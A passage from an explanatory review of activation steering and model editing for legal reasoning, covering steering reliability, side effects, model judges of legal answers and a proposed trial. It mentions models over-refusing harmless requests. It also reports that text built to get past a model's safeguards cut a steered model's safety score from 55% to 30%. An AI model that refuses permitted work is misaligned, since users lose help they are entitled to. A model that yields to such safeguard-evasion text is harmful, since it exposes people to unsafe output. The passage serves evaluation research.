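Behaviours with high agreement were easier to steer and had fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations overlapped less along v.

Suppose that half the examples of answering the other side in a legal dispute distinguish a precedent and half dispute a fact. If the difference vectors for these two kinds of example have equal length and lie at right angles, v points halfway between them and has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. Researchers could calculate these cosines before asking a lawyer to read anything. Braun found that about 150 pairs of examples were enough for a stable vector in most cases. He also tried seven ways of writing the prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked similarly well, so rewording the examples may not help much when a behaviour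 is hard to steer.

Reasoning models may need different methods. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar steered models along a probe's direction for cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, moving the strength from −5 to +5 cut the share of biased answers from 69% to 31%. The same procedure in a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed the share by at most five points, with no consistent trend, although a probe could still detect the bias in its activations. They tested only fixed vectors of this kind and don't rule out that others could work. By contrast, Ward and colleagues had found a backtracking vector that worked in a distilled model but not in its base model. A steering vector for legal reasoning therefore needs testing in the model that lawyers would use.

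The right steering strength also varies. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. Depending on the model and method, only 11% to 23% of the answers both expressed the concept and remained coherent. Those averages include strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so a vector with a tuned strength would do better. The useful range differed between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. An experimenter who picked the best strength for each legal question after seeing the grades would badly overstate how well the method works. The experimenter has to fix the strength beforehand or choose it by a rule that doesn't use the grades.

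### What else does it change?

A vector can succeed at its own task and ruin the answer. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses sparse-autoencoder features to match a description of the wanted behaviour. They asked two Llama models 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, while trying to give the answers one of 14 qualities, such as humour or empathy:

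| Model and method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2 |
| Llama 8B, steered | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| Llama 70B, steered | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |

Steering the smaller model to be "educational and accessible" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing among four options. The researchers counted a missing answer as wrong, so broken formatting may explain some of the drop, as it probably did when Onami and colleagues silenced neurons. The models already sounded professional and analytical on these questions without steering, so a vector for a lawyerly tone would add little.

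Auto Steer chose its own strengths, and a weaker intervention might have done less harm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, describes this trade-off as a behaviour-capability frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tries three strengths:

| Strength | Gain in the wanted behaviour (points) | Largest loss on a protected test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 2 |
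| 1.5 | 13 | 6 |

If the largest acceptable loss is one point, the best setting is 0.5, which gains four points. If a loss of three points is acceptable, the best setting is 1.0, which gains nine. The frontier is the best available gain for each permitted loss, so a fair comparison of two steering methods must use the same permitted loss for both.

Raj applied this to seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour in both directions gave 56 cases. He limited the loss allowed on three tests of knowledge and common sense, then fixed each setting and tried it on new questions. With a one-point limit, the best choice in 32 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24, only nine (37.5%) still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 steered cases did both (72.7%),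 and with a five-point limit, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). Steering usually still changed the behaviour on new questions, but staying within the one-point limit was harder.

Some of the failures at the one-point limit are probably due to sampling error. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, and most of the tests had about 1,500 questions. If steering turned 2.5% of the answers from wrong to right and another 2.5% from right to wrong, the true loss would be zero, but the interval would still extend about one point below zero.

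A frontier also limits losses only on the abilities the researcher chose to measure. At the three-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 of its questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Still, GSM8K, like legal analysis, requires several steps of reasoning, which the three protected tests mostly do not.

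Researchers can't test for every possible side effect, so predicting them would be useful. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a side effect. Some of these effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A steering vector meant to make a model admit doubt in legal analysis could therefore make that analysis less thorough.

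Such lopsided effects explain why comparing two steering vectors is a poor way to predict side effects. The cosine similarity of A with B is the same as that of B with A, and similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation. Ong and colleagues did better with:

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear at a later one, and r is a probe for the other behaviour. Both come from ordinary, unsteered text. For the strongest predicted effects, the formula gave the right direction 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

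About 64% of the variation in side effects followed one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. A vector meant to produce careful analysis might mainly make the model write more, which could mislead a legal grader because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a list of criteria.

### Damage close to the target

Steering is likely to disturb behaviours related to the target even when it leaves unrelated knowledge intact, so broad tests such as MMLU can miss the most relevant damage. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) therefore separates three requirements: steering should preserve general abilities, preserve behaviours close to the target, and keep preserving those behaviours when the input changes.

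Researchers tested this on models that refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds dangerous. Steering should make a model answer those requests and still refuse harmful ones. One method, designed to protect proper refusals, changed Llama 8B's scores on general knowledge and mathematics by no more than two points and lowered its safety score on plain harmful requests only from 97% to 94%. But when the researchers added text designed to get around the model's safeguards, the safety score fell from 55% to 30%, a drop that the other tests would not have revealed.

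A legal equivalent would be a vector that makes a model treat its client's story as doubtful. An exam in history or physics would show little about whether the vector works safely. A more relevant test would check that the model still treats undisputed facts as true, such as the signature on the nondisclosure agreement. A harder test would repeat this check with the same facts presented out of order or by a client who sounds unsure.

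### Why legal answers are hard to grade

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they don't show how the model reached its answer, and steering can have a different effect when the model has to write out its answer. In Raj's experiments, steering for and against flattery worked in free text as it had in multiple choice, but steering for and against hallucination did not. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 out of 4 without steering to about 2.08, whether the steering was meant to increase hallucination or reduce it.

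A written answer can reach the right outcome by applying the wrong rule, so checking the outcome is not enough either. Suppose the pedestrian injured in March 2024 had sued in June 2027. The claim would be late under both the old three-year period, which applies to it, and the new two-year period, which doesn't. A model edited to apply the new period to everyone would therefore be correct that the claim is late. Changing the filing date to June 2026 would expose the mistake, because the model would still call the claim late when it is on time.

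Someone therefore has to read the reasoning, and language models can do this at by far the lowest cost. How well they do it depends on what they have to judge. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts decide whether answers met individual criteria, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.60 between the best models and the experts, and 0.59 between two experts. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) breaks a case into issues and checks whether an answer covers each one and decides it correctly. Korean lawyers who graded this way agreed strongly with each other. Strong models also agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models did not.

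Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human readers gave the same verdict on 88.3% of answers about statutes. The readers accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%, so they would have agreed on about 55.3% by chance:

kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

That is still good agreement, but the task was unusually easy to mark because every question had an official answer. The readers were also two of the paper's authors rather than lawyers.

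Judging whether an argument supports its conclusion is harder. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had models judge whether selected passages justified outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. The models' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and the sample of 30 documents was too small for even that result to be reliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish qualifying exam for members of an appeals board. It always gave higher marks than the examining committee and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges may be more critical.

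Checking a model judge on student essays may not be enough for a steering experiment, where a model writes all the answers. *BenGER* (2026) reports that a model judge's marks on German legal problems were, on average, almost identical to the human reviewers' average, while the reviewers' own marks for one answer differed by 23.9 points. But on a stricter test against one expert's marks, the judge GPT-5.4 mini passed on answers written by people and failed on answers written by models. With so few reviewers, this failure is only a warning sign.

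The other result concerns questions on which lawyers legitimately differ. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same Thai bar-exam answers. Where the marking rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgment, the three examiners split between two coherent readings. The models overwhelmingly sided with the majority. A researcher who chose a model as a judge because it agreed with most lawyers would lose the minority view without noticing, and training another model against that judge could teach it to avoid that view.

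Using several model judges helps somewhat. *GPBam* (2026) uses three models from different developers to mark German public-law essays. It cites evidence that a panel can agree with expert marks more closely than its best member does, by up to 0.15 on a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. Nagl recommends stating criteria in advance as the default when others must be able to check legal marking, and argues that a grader must be able to justify its marks in addition to matching human ones. For a decisive experiment, model judges seem good enough for tuning each method, but lawyers' marks should determine the result.

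### A proposed trial

The following design is a proposal, and nobody has run it. It would take one strong open reasoning model, write the best prompt that the researchers can find, and use that prompt in every condition. Each method would then get the same 500 training cases, with analyses by lawyers and careless versions of the same analyses:

| Condition | How it would use the training cases |
|---|---|
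| Prompt only | To improve the prompt and supply worked examples |
| Computed vector | To subtract the careless analyses' activations from the sound ones' |
| Trained vectors | To optimise one vector per layer |
| Edit | To write the legal rules in the cases into the weights |
| LoRA | To fine-tune on the sound analyses |
| Retrieval | To search the cases and the law they cite |
| Random vectors | Not at all |

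The two steering conditions are separate because only the computed vector can be made without training. Every method would have the same limits on answer length and on computing power, including what is used on failed settings. Researchers would fix all settings before seeing the test, and would discard any that lowered scores by more than three points on general tests, including one of multi-step reasoning.

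The random vectors would be as large as the trained ones, with a new direction for each pair of test cases. Besides random vectors of matching size, Raj tested vectors computed from shuffled labels and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions as much as the real ones did. The real vectors raised the probability of the wanted answer by 12.4 points on average, while all three controls had almost no effect. A trial on legal analysis could use the two extra controls during tuning, when model judges do the grading.

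The test cases would come in pairs that differ in one decisive fact. In one version of the trade-secret dispute, the supplier learned the process by taking the manufacturer's product apart. In the other, it could have done so but didn't. The model would pass a pair only if it decided both cases correctly, under the right rule and for the right reason. A model that always favoured the plaintiff would get half of the cases right but pass no pairs. A smaller set of pairs would differ only in something irrelevant, such as the size of the supplier's business, to catch models that change their decision whenever a fact changes.

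All the test cases would come from jurisdictions absent from the training cases, including an invented one that no model could have memorised. The first round would mainly test reasoning, because every condition would have the relevant law in its prompt. The second round would leave the law out of the prompt. The researchers would get the new statutes shortly beforehand and could write them into the edited model, train on them or add them to the search system. There is no obvious way to add a new statute to a computed vector, and the second round would show how much that matters.

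Two lawyers would read each answer without knowing which condition produced it, and a third would settle disagreements. The set would include answers that practising lawyers wrote from the same legal texts, to set the standard. For some cases, the graders would also choose the better of two answers, because Yang and colleagues found that such choices matched intended quality more closely than rubric scores did.

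If two conditions disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, 300 pairs would be enough to estimate the difference between their pass rates to within about five percentage points. Two readings per case under each of seven conditions would make 8,400 readings for the 600 cases. At 15 minutes per reading, one round would take 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of one lawyer's work. A pilot with 50 pairs could first remove the conditions with little chance of success. The researchers should repeat the trial in a second family of models because steering has often failed to carry over between models.

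The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| A steered or edited model clearly beats the prompt and random vectors, and comes within five points of the lawyers in both rounds | The intervention is sufficient for this kind of case |
| It does so only when the law is in the prompt | It can bring out the reasoning, but the knowledge has to come from elsewhere |
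| Trained vectors succeed and the computed vector fails | A small change is enough, but finding it takes training |
| Steering improves single cases but not pairs | The vector shifts verdicts without improving the analysis |
| Random vectors help just as much | The gain comes from format or chance |
| LoRA or retrieval approaches the lawyers, and steering and editing stay more than five points below them | Steering and editing, as tested, are not sufficient |
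| No condition approaches the lawyers | The model or the training cases may be too weak to tell |

Pass rates alone wouldn't show why a method worked. To test the mechanism, researchers could borrow methods from other fields, such as measuring how much of the gap scrambled vectors recover, editing an intermediate finding, and asking questions about an edit's ripple effects. A failure would count only against the vectors and edits tested, because nobody can try them all. But if a steered model passed test pairs from an unfamiliar jurisdiction as often as lawyers did, the result would be very hard to explain as a change of style.
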